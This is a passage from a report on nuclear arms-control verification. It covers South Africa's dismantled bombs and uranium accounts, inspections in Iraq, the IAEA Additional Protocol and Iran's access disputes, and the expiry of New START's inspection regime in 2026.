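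The inspectors soon suspected a past weapons programme and asked to visit Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari desert. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes a corrugated metal building there, about 20 metres wide, which the inspectors' hosts said the air force used as a store and workshop. The inspectors took samples and reported no evidence of nuclear testing, and South Africa had in fact never exploded a bomb there. But Stumpf later disclosed that in 1987 South Africa had put up a corrugated iron shed over one of two shafts dug for nuclear tests. This was presumably the building the inspectors saw.

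South Africa let inspectors into every place they asked to see, but they could still visit a relevant building without learning its purpose.

### The disclosure of 1993

On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told Parliament about the bombs. A week earlier he had ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents, and they finished the day before his speech. By then they had also destroyed the sensitive weapon parts or damaged them beyond reuse.

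De Klerk invited the IAEA to examine what was left. Stumpf describes South Africa's standing offer to the agency as "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason". Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, reports two agreed exceptions. Inspectors could not ask who abroad had supplied the programme, since the answers might have led to prosecutions for breaking sanctions, or about the military systems that would have delivered the bombs. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who inspected both South Africa and Iraq, thinks these limits were reasonable and did not stop the inspectors from reaching a conclusion.

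The inspectors had to work from what the officials had kept. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), this included logbooks from the bombs' construction, short handwritten lists of the parts removed from them, and some of the damaged parts. The identification numbers on the parts matched the records. But nobody had recorded the dismantling of the first bomb, which South Africa had built for a demonstration test, or how much natural and depleted uranium the programme had used.

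The inspectors then asked South Africa to destroy any remaining drawings and parts that could help someone build a bomb, and to destroy its archive after three months. This was a sensible precaution against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it meant that nobody could repeat the investigation. Kelley adds that in the late 1990s the IAEA lost its own files on the daily work. Some of them turned up in 2008 and were shredded.

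In July 1993 South African crews filled the test shafts with sand and concrete while inspectors watched. An inspector interviewed for PNNL's *Estimating HEU Production in South Africa* recalled that at first the falling sand compressed the air in the shaft, and the air blew the sand back out.

### Accounting for the uranium

The most important question was whether South Africa had kept enough uranium for another bomb. A single pilot plant had made all the country's highly enriched uranium, so the inspectors could compare what the plant should have produced with what the government now held.

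Natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. An enrichment plant splits it into a small amount of product with much more uranium-235 and a large amount of waste, called tails, with less. The uranium-235 missing from the tails should be in the product. If *T* is the weight of the tails and *f*, *t* and *p* are the fractions of uranium-235 in the feed, tails and product, then the weight of the product, *P*, is:

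*P* = *T* × (*f* − *t*) ÷ (*p* − *f*)

Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, attributed 295,038 kilograms of tails to making uranium for weapons. These tails averaged 0.456 per cent uranium-235. If the product was 90 per cent uranium-235, the plant made about 843 kilograms of it (295,038 × 0.00255 ÷ 0.89289), including about 758 kilograms of uranium-235.

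South Africa kept the size of its stock secret. Cochran inferred from Stumpf's public remarks that the stock contained 88 to 105 kilograms less uranium-235 than this method predicted, roughly enough for two more bombs.

However, the plant's operators had regarded the tails as almost worthless and had never measured them accurately. The Atomic Energy Corporation put the standard error of the 0.456 per cent figure at 0.071 percentage points, which makes a large difference to the result:

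| Uranium-235 in the tails | Calculated uranium-235 in the product |
|---|---|
| 0.385% | 969 kg |
| 0.456% | 758 kg |
| 0.527% | 547 kg |

An error of this ordinary size changes the result by 211 kilograms, about twice the discrepancy. The balance was therefore consistent with an honest declaration, but also with a hidden stock large enough for several bombs. Cochran wanted the tails measured again, although he pointed out that better measurements could increase the discrepancy as well as reduce it.

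The inspectors instead used the plant's operating records. Safeguards agreements require a state to keep such records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. They showed when each part of the plant was running, what went in and came out and, from 1980, how much electricity the plant used. For example, an accident in August 1979 stopped the plant, and it did not deliver highly enriched uranium again until July 1981. The plant's former staff explained the chemical losses peculiar to its process. With the records and these explanations, the inspectors could estimate how much enriched uranium the plant could have made. The inspector in the PNNL interview says he reached his figure before he knew what South Africa had declared, so he could not have adjusted it to fit.

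In 1992 the IAEA reported an "apparent discrepancy" in the uranium-235. A year later it said that explanations from South African officials and a closer study of the records had substantially reduced the discrepancy. It said it was "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced, though this falls short of proof. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) estimates total production at about 990 kilograms, with an average enrichment of 68 per cent. This implies about 673 kilograms of uranium-235, close to the stock that Cochran inferred.

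### What South Africa gained

South Africa was allowed to keep the uranium because, according to Kelley, other governments trusted it, whereas the United States later removed even a storage cylinder of uranium compound from Libya. South Africa has used some of the metal to make medical isotopes. In 2024 a minister confirmed that the country still had a stockpile, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024). The IAEA monitors the stockpile remotely around the clock.

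Stumpf also credits openness with helping South Africa regain international acceptance. The country joined the groups that control nuclear exports and helped negotiate a treaty to keep Africa free of nuclear weapons. But it held its first fully democratic election in April 1994, which probably did more for its reputation than the inspections did.

South Africa's openness had limits. *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* points out that the country also had chemical and biological weapons programmes, and that no international body verified their dismantlement.

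### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq had signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement long before South Africa did, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited the three nuclear facilities it had declared. After a US-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in early 1991, the UN Security Council ordered much broader inspections. It created a special commission, UNSCOM, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and gave the nuclear work to an IAEA "Action Team". The inspectors could go anywhere and question anyone, and Iraq had no say over their nationality, their equipment or how long they stayed.

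Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and listed only what the IAEA already knew about. Within weeks, inspectors found tonnes of undeclared nuclear material and many secret facilities. Iraq had hidden all of this while passing its regular inspections, and that discovery later led governments to write the Additional Protocol.

The stand-off in the car park followed dawn raids on two office buildings that American intelligence had identified. Iraqi officials took back the papers from the first building. The next day the inspectors seized more papers at the second and refused to hand them over, and the stand-off lasted until Iraq let them leave. They had already smuggled out two progress reports on the weapons programme, and these reports guided inspections for years.

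Inspections in Iraq took far more work than in South Africa. Kelley estimates that nuclear inspectors spent about 3,000 person-days in the field in Iraq from 1991 to 1995. In South Africa, investigating the bombs took about 30 person-days, and checking the uranium accounts took hundreds more.

The Iraq inspectors also made mistakes. Some accused Iraq of nuclear work on the basis of samples that had been contaminated at the IAEA. At first, UNSCOM thought the job might take only 90 days. The Action Team feared that inspections would end before it had finished, so it hurried to destroy equipment and lost evidence about how far the Iraqis had got.

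Even with almost unlimited rights, inspectors in Iraq did not find everything. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the nuclear weapons programme, defected to Jordan. Iraq then released many documents it had withheld. According to Coe and Vaynman, his defection exposed most of the biological weapons programme and parts of the nuclear one that Iraq had concealed until then.

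### Obstruction after the weapons were gone

Coe and Vaynman write that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once the UN lifted its sanctions. Yet it kept blocking inspectors. Ritter (2000) recounts in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* that UNSCOM withdrew in December 1998 and that the Security Council replaced it with a new commission a year later.

Coe and Vaynman rely on Gregory Koblentz, who argues that Saddam obstructed the inspectors because he thought they would help his enemies overthrow him. The United States was secretly supporting Iraqis who wanted to do so. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and inspectors could learn how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and keeping Saddam safe. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed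 involved sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Their fear had some basis. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Kelley describes other links to intelligence agencies that the teams knew about. Nearly all the Americans on the first nuclear inspections came from the intelligence units of the US Department of Energy. Intelligence officers from several coalition countries briefed inspectors in Bahrain on their way into Iraq and questioned them on their way out.

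The IAEA needed this help because it had no experts of its own on the centrifuges Iraq had been developing to enrich uranium. But it disliked losing control of the teams, and it used its own employees, with one exception, for the weapons investigation in South Africa.

The rival explanation is that Saddam was bluffing. *Beware of Dog*, an article in a student journal, uses the FBI's interrogations of him after his capture to argue that he wanted Iran and other enemies to believe he still had banned weapons. It calls this a feasible explanation for the gap between what he said and what he had. Coe and Vaynman think American investigators who reached similar conclusions after the war misread his motives.

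Koblentz's explanation is better supported. The recordings date from the time of the inspections, whereas Saddam spoke to the FBI afterwards, as a prisoner explaining himself. A bluff also does not explain why Iraq mostly obstructed visits to palaces and security offices, since blocking inspectors at a chemical plant would have frightened Iran at least as much. But Saddam may have had both motives, protecting himself while welcoming Iran's doubts.

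### How Washington read the refusals

American officials mostly took obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, a natural assumption given what it had hidden until 1995. Some intelligence analysts, though, pointed out that Saddam might be worried about his own security. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) adds that Saddam knew the state of his weapons programmes and felt that the United States must know it too, so he may not have realized how his refusals looked.

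A blocked visit is stronger evidence of banned weapons when Iraq has little other reason to block it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Iraq has such weapons, and that it would block 90 per cent of visits to palaces if it had them. If Iraq would block only 10 per cent without them, a single blocked visit raises the analyst's estimate to 90 per cent. But if Iraq would block 80 per cent even without them, because its ruler fears a coup, the estimate rises only to 53 per cent.

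Iraq began to cooperate extensively shortly before the 2003 invasion. Inspectors searched trading companies and found documents that contradicted Western claims of a current nuclear weapons programme. Kelley says the IAEA thoroughly documented that no such programme existed. The invasion still went ahead. American intelligence agencies had concluded in 2002, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. The lack of direct evidence did not surprise them because they considered Iraq so good at concealment.

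In South Africa, by contrast, the IAEA accepted that poor measurements could explain the remaining discrepancy in the uranium accounts. It had good reason to accept this, because it had years of records and plant staff answered its questions. But inspectors still could not rule out a hidden stock in South Africa, just as they could not prove that Iraq was no longer hiding anything.

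## The Additional Protocol: looking for undeclared nuclear work

Inspectors in Iraq had powers that no undefeated country would have accepted, and South Africa's government wanted the inspectors there to succeed. The IAEA still needed rules for other countries. In May 1997 its Board of Governors, a group of member governments, approved the Model Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for undeclared nuclear work even in countries not accused of anything. By June 2026, 140 countries without nuclear weapons had brought a version of it into force.

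### What the 1972 safeguards checked

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The standard agreement, which the IAEA published in 1972, works much like a financial audit. A state reports how much uranium and plutonium each facility holds and how the amounts change. Inspectors compare the reports with what they can count, weigh and measure, and they leave seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

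Checking a declared plant's uranium accounts is a good way to catch a government that takes uranium out of it. But a government could also obtain uranium secretly and enrich it at a plant it never reported, and the accounts at the declared plants would still balance. During routine inspections, inspectors could visit only agreed "strategic points" inside declared facilities. Iraq did some of its secret work at Tuwaitha, a complex that inspectors had been visiting regularly.

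Governments had set these limits deliberately. West Germany and Japan had large nuclear industries, and they worried that inspectors would interrupt work and learn commercial secrets while their competitors in the nuclear-armed states had no inspectors.

A state could also spend years building a new plant without telling anyone, because it normally didn't have to describe a facility until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. In 1992 the Board changed the rule so that states would report a new facility as soon as they decided to build it.

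The 1972 agreement did let the IAEA look elsewhere through a special inspection. In 1992, samples from North Korea suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and American satellite images showed what looked like hidden waste stores. In February 1993, the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it was leaving the treaty. Requesting a special inspection was in effect an accusation, so the IAEA could not use such inspections for ordinary checking.

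### Old powers and new ones

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform that it called Programme 93+2 because officials planned to finish it in two years. They first had to decide how much they could do without a new legal text.

*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) describes two positions on the IAEA's powers. Spain leaned towards the view that the IAEA already had a duty to check that a state had no undeclared material, so it must also have the powers it needed to do so. Egypt leaned towards the view that a state had accepted only the powers that its agreement spelled out. IAEA officials pointed out that states could always allow extra visits voluntarily, but could just as easily stop allowing them.

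In 1995 the officials divided their proposals into two parts. The first included environmental sampling at places inspectors already visited and fuller use of published information, and they could begin it at once. The second part needed new legal authority because it involved places and activities without declared nuclear material.

Rosenthal and colleagues find that governments debated the legal question surprisingly little, because most preferred a new text to a long argument about the old one. The drawback is that the IAEA can now hardly claim the same powers in a country that has not accepted the Protocol.

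### What a swipe can show

In environmental sampling, an inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory searches the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium. A particle of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram, yet the laboratory can measure what share of its uranium is uranium-235. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium to 4 per cent, it needs to explain a particle enriched to 90 per cent.

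A particle of enriched uranium may have an innocent explanation. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Iranian facilities where Iran had declared none. Iran said that imported centrifuge parts had arrived contaminated, and the IAEA largely confirmed this by examining similar parts from Pakistan. A particle also does not show how much uranium was there, so inspectors usually have to ask more questions after finding one.

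### The wider declaration

A committee of member states negotiated the Protocol between July 1996 and April 1997. A country that accepts it must describe much more of its nuclear industry: uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make parts for centrifuges, and exports of specialized equipment. The country must also report its approved plans for the next ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

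The IAEA can then check whether these facts fit together. Suppose a country declares a factory that made 2,000 centrifuge rotors last year, but the country installed only 500 new centrifuges at its one enrichment plant and reported no exports. The IAEA can ask where the other rotors are, even though no uranium is missing.

The IAEA also compares a state's declarations with inspectors' findings and outside information. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a database that collects news reports, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day. Analysts check the entries by hand and use them in roughly yearly reviews of each country.

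Negotiators worried about how much a government could make private companies reveal. For some private activities, the Protocol therefore requires governments only to make "every reasonable effort" to obtain the information. Negotiators also dropped a proposal for the IAEA to verify certain imports.

### Where inspectors may go

Complementary access has different rules for different places.

| Place | Reason for the visit | What inspectors may do | If the host cannot give access |
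|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a declared nuclear site | Check that there is no undeclared material or activity | Look around, take swipes, use radiation detectors, apply seals | No exception |
| Mines, waste stores and other places with declared material outside the usual inspections | The same | Also count and measure material and examine records | No exception |
| Closed nuclear facilities | Confirm that they are closed | Same as on a nuclear site | No exception |
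| Other declared places, such as a centrifuge-parts factory | Settle a question or inconsistency | Look around, take swipes, use radiation detectors, examine production and shipping records | Host must try to answer by other means |
| Any other place the IAEA names | Settle a question or inconsistency | Take swipes first, and look around only if these do not settle it | Host must try to offer a nearby place or other means |

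Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site for an ordinary inspection and want to see another building there, they need to give only two hours. The host must also issue inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year (NTI, 2021), so it cannot delay a team by processing visas slowly.

The IAEA has to give its reasons for a visit in writing. If it has a question about a declaration, it normally has to let the government answer before it asks to visit. The government may send escorts, as long as they do not delay the inspectors.

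Article 4 of the Protocol also forbids the IAEA to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors can't visit each building on a country's list in turn. Governments wanted this rule because they were about to declare far more places than before and did not want routine inspections at each one. The IAEA can still visit a building on a nuclear site without suspecting anything there, as long as it is selective about which buildings it visits.

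The rules on managed access in Article 7 resemble those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A host government may ask for restrictions to protect commercial secrets, meet safety or security requirements, or keep inspectors from learning information that would help someone build a bomb. General military secrecy is not one of these grounds, so a government that wants to hide an unrelated missile from inspectors has to negotiate what they will see.

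### A warehouse near Tehran

In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the United Nations that Iran was hiding nuclear equipment in a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. Commercial satellite images showed shipping containers had been leaving the site that year. Iran was applying the Protocol at the time, so the IAEA could ask to visit a place Iran had never declared.

Inspectors took swipe samples there in February 2019, after the containers had gone. Laboratories found particles of processed natural uranium, which ordinary soil would not explain. The IAEA asked Iran where the particles had come from and, over the next few years, judged its answers not technically credible. Iran also kept inspectors out of two other undeclared sites for months. When they took samples there in 2020, they found uranium particles at both.

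The Board eventually asked for a full assessment of possible undeclared material in Iran. In the resulting report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA concluded that Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, left over from an earlier secret programme. The IAEA did not know where the items had gone. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement.

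More than six years passed between the swipes and that finding, and the inspectors spent most of this time waiting for explanations. The case also shows that 24 hours' notice is less of a weakness than it seems, because somebody had months to empty the warehouse and still left uranium behind. But the inspectors could not learn from the swipes what had been in the containers or where to look for them.

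### Why governments accepted it

After the discoveries in Iraq, few governments could argue that the old safeguards were enough. But this does not explain why countries with nothing to hide agreed to open more of their own industry to inspectors, since they could have supported tougher inspections only for suspected countries.

Countries accepted the Additional Protocol partly because they expected fewer ordinary inspections in return. If the IAEA has good reason to think that a country has no secret plant for turning spent reactor fuel into plutonium, it can check the spent fuel less often. For such countries, it lengthened its target time for detecting diverted spent fuel from three months to a year. This mattered most to countries with many reactors, such as Japan and Germany.

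Those countries also wanted the nuclear-armed states to accept some of the burden. In October 1996, India and the five nuclear powers recognized by the treaty argued that the Protocol's title should refer only to agreements with countries that had given up nuclear weapons. By January, most of the five had decided to accept some of the Protocol's measures. Rosenthal and colleagues think the Board could not have reached a consensus without these commitments.

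Each of the five nuclear powers chose which measures to accept, and the American version lets the government exclude places for national security reasons. These commitments did little to find secret bombs, since all five countries openly have nuclear weapons. Their main purpose was fairness, as it had been when the Soviets monitored the plant in Utah under the INF Treaty.

Each country decides whether to sign the Protocol, and the Board approves each agreement separately. This voluntary approach made the text easier to adopt in 1997 but left out some of the countries where inspectors would most like to use it.

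### Who has accepted it and who has not

The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives figures for 2025 that add up to 138 countries with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. Guinea and Somalia joined them in 2026, bringing the total to 140. This total excludes the five recognized nuclear powers and India, which have accepted separate versions of the Protocol.

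The IAEA drew what it calls the broader conclusion for 75 of the 138 countries, finding that all nuclear material there remained in peaceful use. It was still evaluating the other 63. For countries without a Protocol, it can normally conclude only that the *declared* material remained in peaceful use.

At the end of 2024, 47 countries had a comprehensive agreement but no Protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Many of them have little or no nuclear industry. Some had signed a Protocol but not yet brought it into force, including Algeria, which signed in 2018, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*.

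The refusals by Brazil and Egypt are more serious. Brazil has said it will not accept more obligations until the nuclear powers make progress towards disarmament. It also wants to protect its enrichment technology, and in 2004 it put screens around centrifuges so inspectors could not see them. Argentina, which shares a system of mutual nuclear inspections with Brazil, has also stayed out. Egypt objects to accepting more inspections while Israel remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During the negotiations, it wanted the Protocol to apply to every state.

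These complaints about unequal treatment are reasonable, but they do not help the IAEA rule out secret work in the countries that make them. Countries that stay out of the Protocol face some disadvantages. Australia, for instance, made joining it a condition for selling uranium to countries without nuclear weapons.

### Iran's acceptance and withdrawal

Iran signed a Protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it. It has twice applied the Protocol voluntarily and twice stopped.

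| Period | Iran's position |
|---|---|
| December 2003 – February 2006 | Applied the Protocol |
| February 2006 – January 2016 | Accepted inspections only under its ordinary safeguards agreement |
| January 2016 – February 2021 | Applied the Protocol under a nuclear deal with the United States and other powers |
| February 2021 – June 2025 | Allowed no complementary access but still admitted inspectors to declared nuclear facilities |
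| Since June 2025 | Has kept inspectors out of the bombed facilities and, for much of the time, most others |

Iran stopped applying the Protocol in 2006, after the Board voted to report it to the UN Security Council. The second time, its parliament ordered the government to stop after almost three years of renewed American sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Both times, Iran was responding to outside pressure, and it could withdraw access without leaving a treaty because it had never ratified the Protocol.

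In June 2025, one day after the Board's finding of non-compliance, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, and by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding more information, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

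The most urgent question is what happened to Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent when the bombing began. At 60 per cent, that stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the stock would be enough for about ten after further enrichment.

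Some of this uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. On 6 February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed vehicles regularly moving around the tunnel entrance, and asked to inspect the material. Iran refused the same day, saying the site had been illegally attacked. The IAEA made this request under the old safeguards agreement, because the uranium was declared. As at Turquzabad, it had satellite images of suspicious movement, but this time its inspectors could not visit, so it could not reach a conclusion.

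The IAEA knows even less about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran first told it about in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing started. They still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Since 2021 Iran has refused to follow the rule that would have required it to report the plant when it decided to build one.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped once more. In June, Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal to end the war. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran's promise not to build a bomb would need "very strong" verification, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). But since the February attacks, the IAEA has reported inspections only at the Bushehr power plant, which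 runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

Iran's nuclear chief said in August that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until rules for wartime inspections were agreed, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). In November Iran told the IAEA that monitoring talks could not go ahead while President Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and demanded that the IAEA keep its information confidential. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reported this, citing a confidential IAEA report.

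*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. They are probably right about the lack of a technical reason. Iran's refusal is weak evidence that it is hiding the uranium to keep the option of building a bomb, though it may well be doing so. After two bombing campaigns in nine months, Iran has another reason for secrecy, as Saddam did. Managed access cannot do much about that reason, because inspectors have to find out where the uranium is, which an attacker would also want to know.

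## New START and the end of inspections in 2026

American and Russian inspections resumed in April 2011, two months after New START entered into force. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev had signed the treaty in Prague a year earlier. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The treaty lasted 15 years, but the two countries inspected each other for only the first nine.

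### Eighteen inspections a year

Each side could carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten, called Type One, were at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers. The other eight, called Type Two, were at places such as storage depots, repair shops and test ranges. Inspectors also used Type Two visits to check that closed sites had stayed closed and that the other side had destroyed the weapons it had taken off its list.

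At a base, inspectors checked the serial numbers, or "unique identifiers", of missiles and heavy bombers against a shared database. They could also choose one missile and count its warheads.

This count was more exact than under START because, as the Congressional Research Service explains, the new database listed the number of warheads on each missile rather than a fixed number for its type. Bombers were an exception, since each counted as one warhead however many it could carry. The host could still cover a missile's re-entry vehicles but had to cover each one separately.

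The two sides also sent each other about 2,000 notifications a year and a complete set of data every six months, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations article *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) reports that the negotiators had settled details as small as the two rolls of adhesive tape that inspectors could bring.

### Leaner or weaker than START?

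| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Short-notice inspections a year | 28 | 18 |
| Russian sites open to inspection | 60 | 34 |
| Inspections per Russian site a year | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Warhead inspections a year | 10 | 10 |
| Time to bring inspectors to the site they name | 9 hours | 24 hours |
| Resident monitors at missile factories | Yes | No |
| Requests to display weapons in the open | 7 a year | None |

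Supporters of the treaty said inspectors could do the same work in fewer visits. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that one Type One inspection covered what had taken two inspections under START, one to check the data and one to count warheads. By that count, New START's 18 inspections were equivalent to 28 under START, and there were fewer Russian sites to inspect.

Critics thought inspections should become stricter as arsenals shrink. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010) lists the verification measures that had been lost, and its complaints about mobile missiles were the most serious. The Americans had left the factory at Votkinsk in December 2009, so they no longer counted new missiles at the gate. They could no longer visit a base after its launchers returned from an exercise. They also lost the right to watch Russia destroy mobile missiles, and could only view the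 debris from half of the destroyed first stages, twice a year.

The treaty's defenders replied that the United States had already counted these missiles for 15 years, and that Russia was adding only six or seven a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s. This was a reasonable answer in 2010, but the Americans were relying on knowledge gained under START, which would become less useful as Russia replaced its missiles.

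Some of the other criticisms were weaker. The rule on individual covers did address the oversized Russian warhead covers, which Heritage complained the negotiators had not fixed. The longer journey time also mattered less than it seemed, because the host had to lock down a base within an hour of learning that inspectors had chosen it. That hour still left a gap, and Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, cite the chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, as saying that Russia often had time to drive mobile launchers out.

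Heritage made a better technical point about decoys. START required the host to prove that an extra object on a missile was not a re-entry vehicle. New START instead let inspectors use a neutron detector to check whether the object was nuclear, but such a detector can miss a warhead that uses highly enriched uranium.

### From a pause to a suspension

In 2020 the two governments agreed to stop inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They also stopped meetings of the commission that handled disputes but continued to exchange data. President Trump's first administration offered a short extension of the treaty if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Russia refused. On 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire, President Biden and President Putin agreed to extend it for five years, the only extension it allowed.

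In the second half of 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States tried to restart inspections, and Russia refused. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He complained that the West wanted both to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia and to get into Russian nuclear facilities.

Putin was using New START as leverage as well as keeping inspectors out. Soviet leaders had often called inspection a cover for espionage, and the complaint carried more weight while the United States was arming Ukraine. But Russia also stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry, which it could have sent without admitting inspectors. Putin said Russia would return to the treaty only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and Britain and France joined arms control talks.

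Russia said it would stay within the treaty's main limits. The United States called the suspension unlawful. By June 2023 it was withholding its own data, notifications and telemetry and barring Russian inspectors. The two countries still told each other about missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

### What American analysts could still conclude

In January 2025 the State Department reported "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits, but it was less sure about small violations. It judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times (quoted in Liang and Kimball, *New START on the Brink*, 2026). Analysts reached this conclusion with satellites and other national technical means.

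Inspectors would have reduced the doubt but might not have removed it. If Russia had 300 deployed missiles and 15 of them each carried one undeclared extra warhead, ten random inspections would have about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of the 15. Data exchanges would also have helped, because Russia would have had to state a total that the Americans could compare with their own estimate.

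The State Department's duty to report to Congress ended when the treaty expired. NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't* notes that the public has therefore lost the unclassified versions of its reports too.

### The last offer

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) points out that the offer did not include verification. Trump said in October that the offer sounded like a good idea. In January 2026 he told The New York Times, "If it expires, it expires", and said he wanted a better agreement that included China. He apparently never gave Moscow a formal answer before the deadline.

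Some members of Congress were glad to let the treaty expire. In a letter of 13 January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) told Secretary of State Marco Rubio that Russia had repeatedly violated the treaty and exploited its terms, while the treaty constrained the United States.

If Trump had accepted the offer, the United States would have been roughly where it had been since 2023, with a Russian promise about warheads that it could only partly check. It would have gained some time to negotiate, but inspections would not have resumed.

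New START expired on 5 February 2026. That day, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", and on 6 February Rubio said that arms control could no longer involve only the United States and Russia. According to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026), Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said on 12 February that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. The United States made no matching promise. *State Department Official*, an Antiwar.com article, reports that the department's arms control chief, Christopher Yeaw, denied there was even a "gentlemen's agreement".

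In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the United States and Russia were not talking and that Moscow saw no point in new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026)). On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but announced no steps towards limits. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two countries make deep cuts before it joins arms control, a possible change according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

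The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026). In December, the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) found that negotiations had still not begun.

### How much the United States lost

Both countries can now put more warheads on their existing missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The United States could add up to 400 on land, but this would take years. More realistically, it could add 400 to 500 at sea, which would take many months.

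Satellite images may show some of this work, but analysts cannot easily use them to count the added warheads. If an American planner knew only that Russia had started at the limit of 1,550 warheads and might have added up to 700, the estimate would range from 1,550 to 2,250. Michael Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, told CFR that intelligence estimates would widen like this and that commanders would probably ask for more weapons as a result.

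The promise between the United States and Russia not to interfere with each other's satellites, which dated from 1972, has also lapsed. If an early-warning satellite stops working now, analysts have more reason to suspect an attack.

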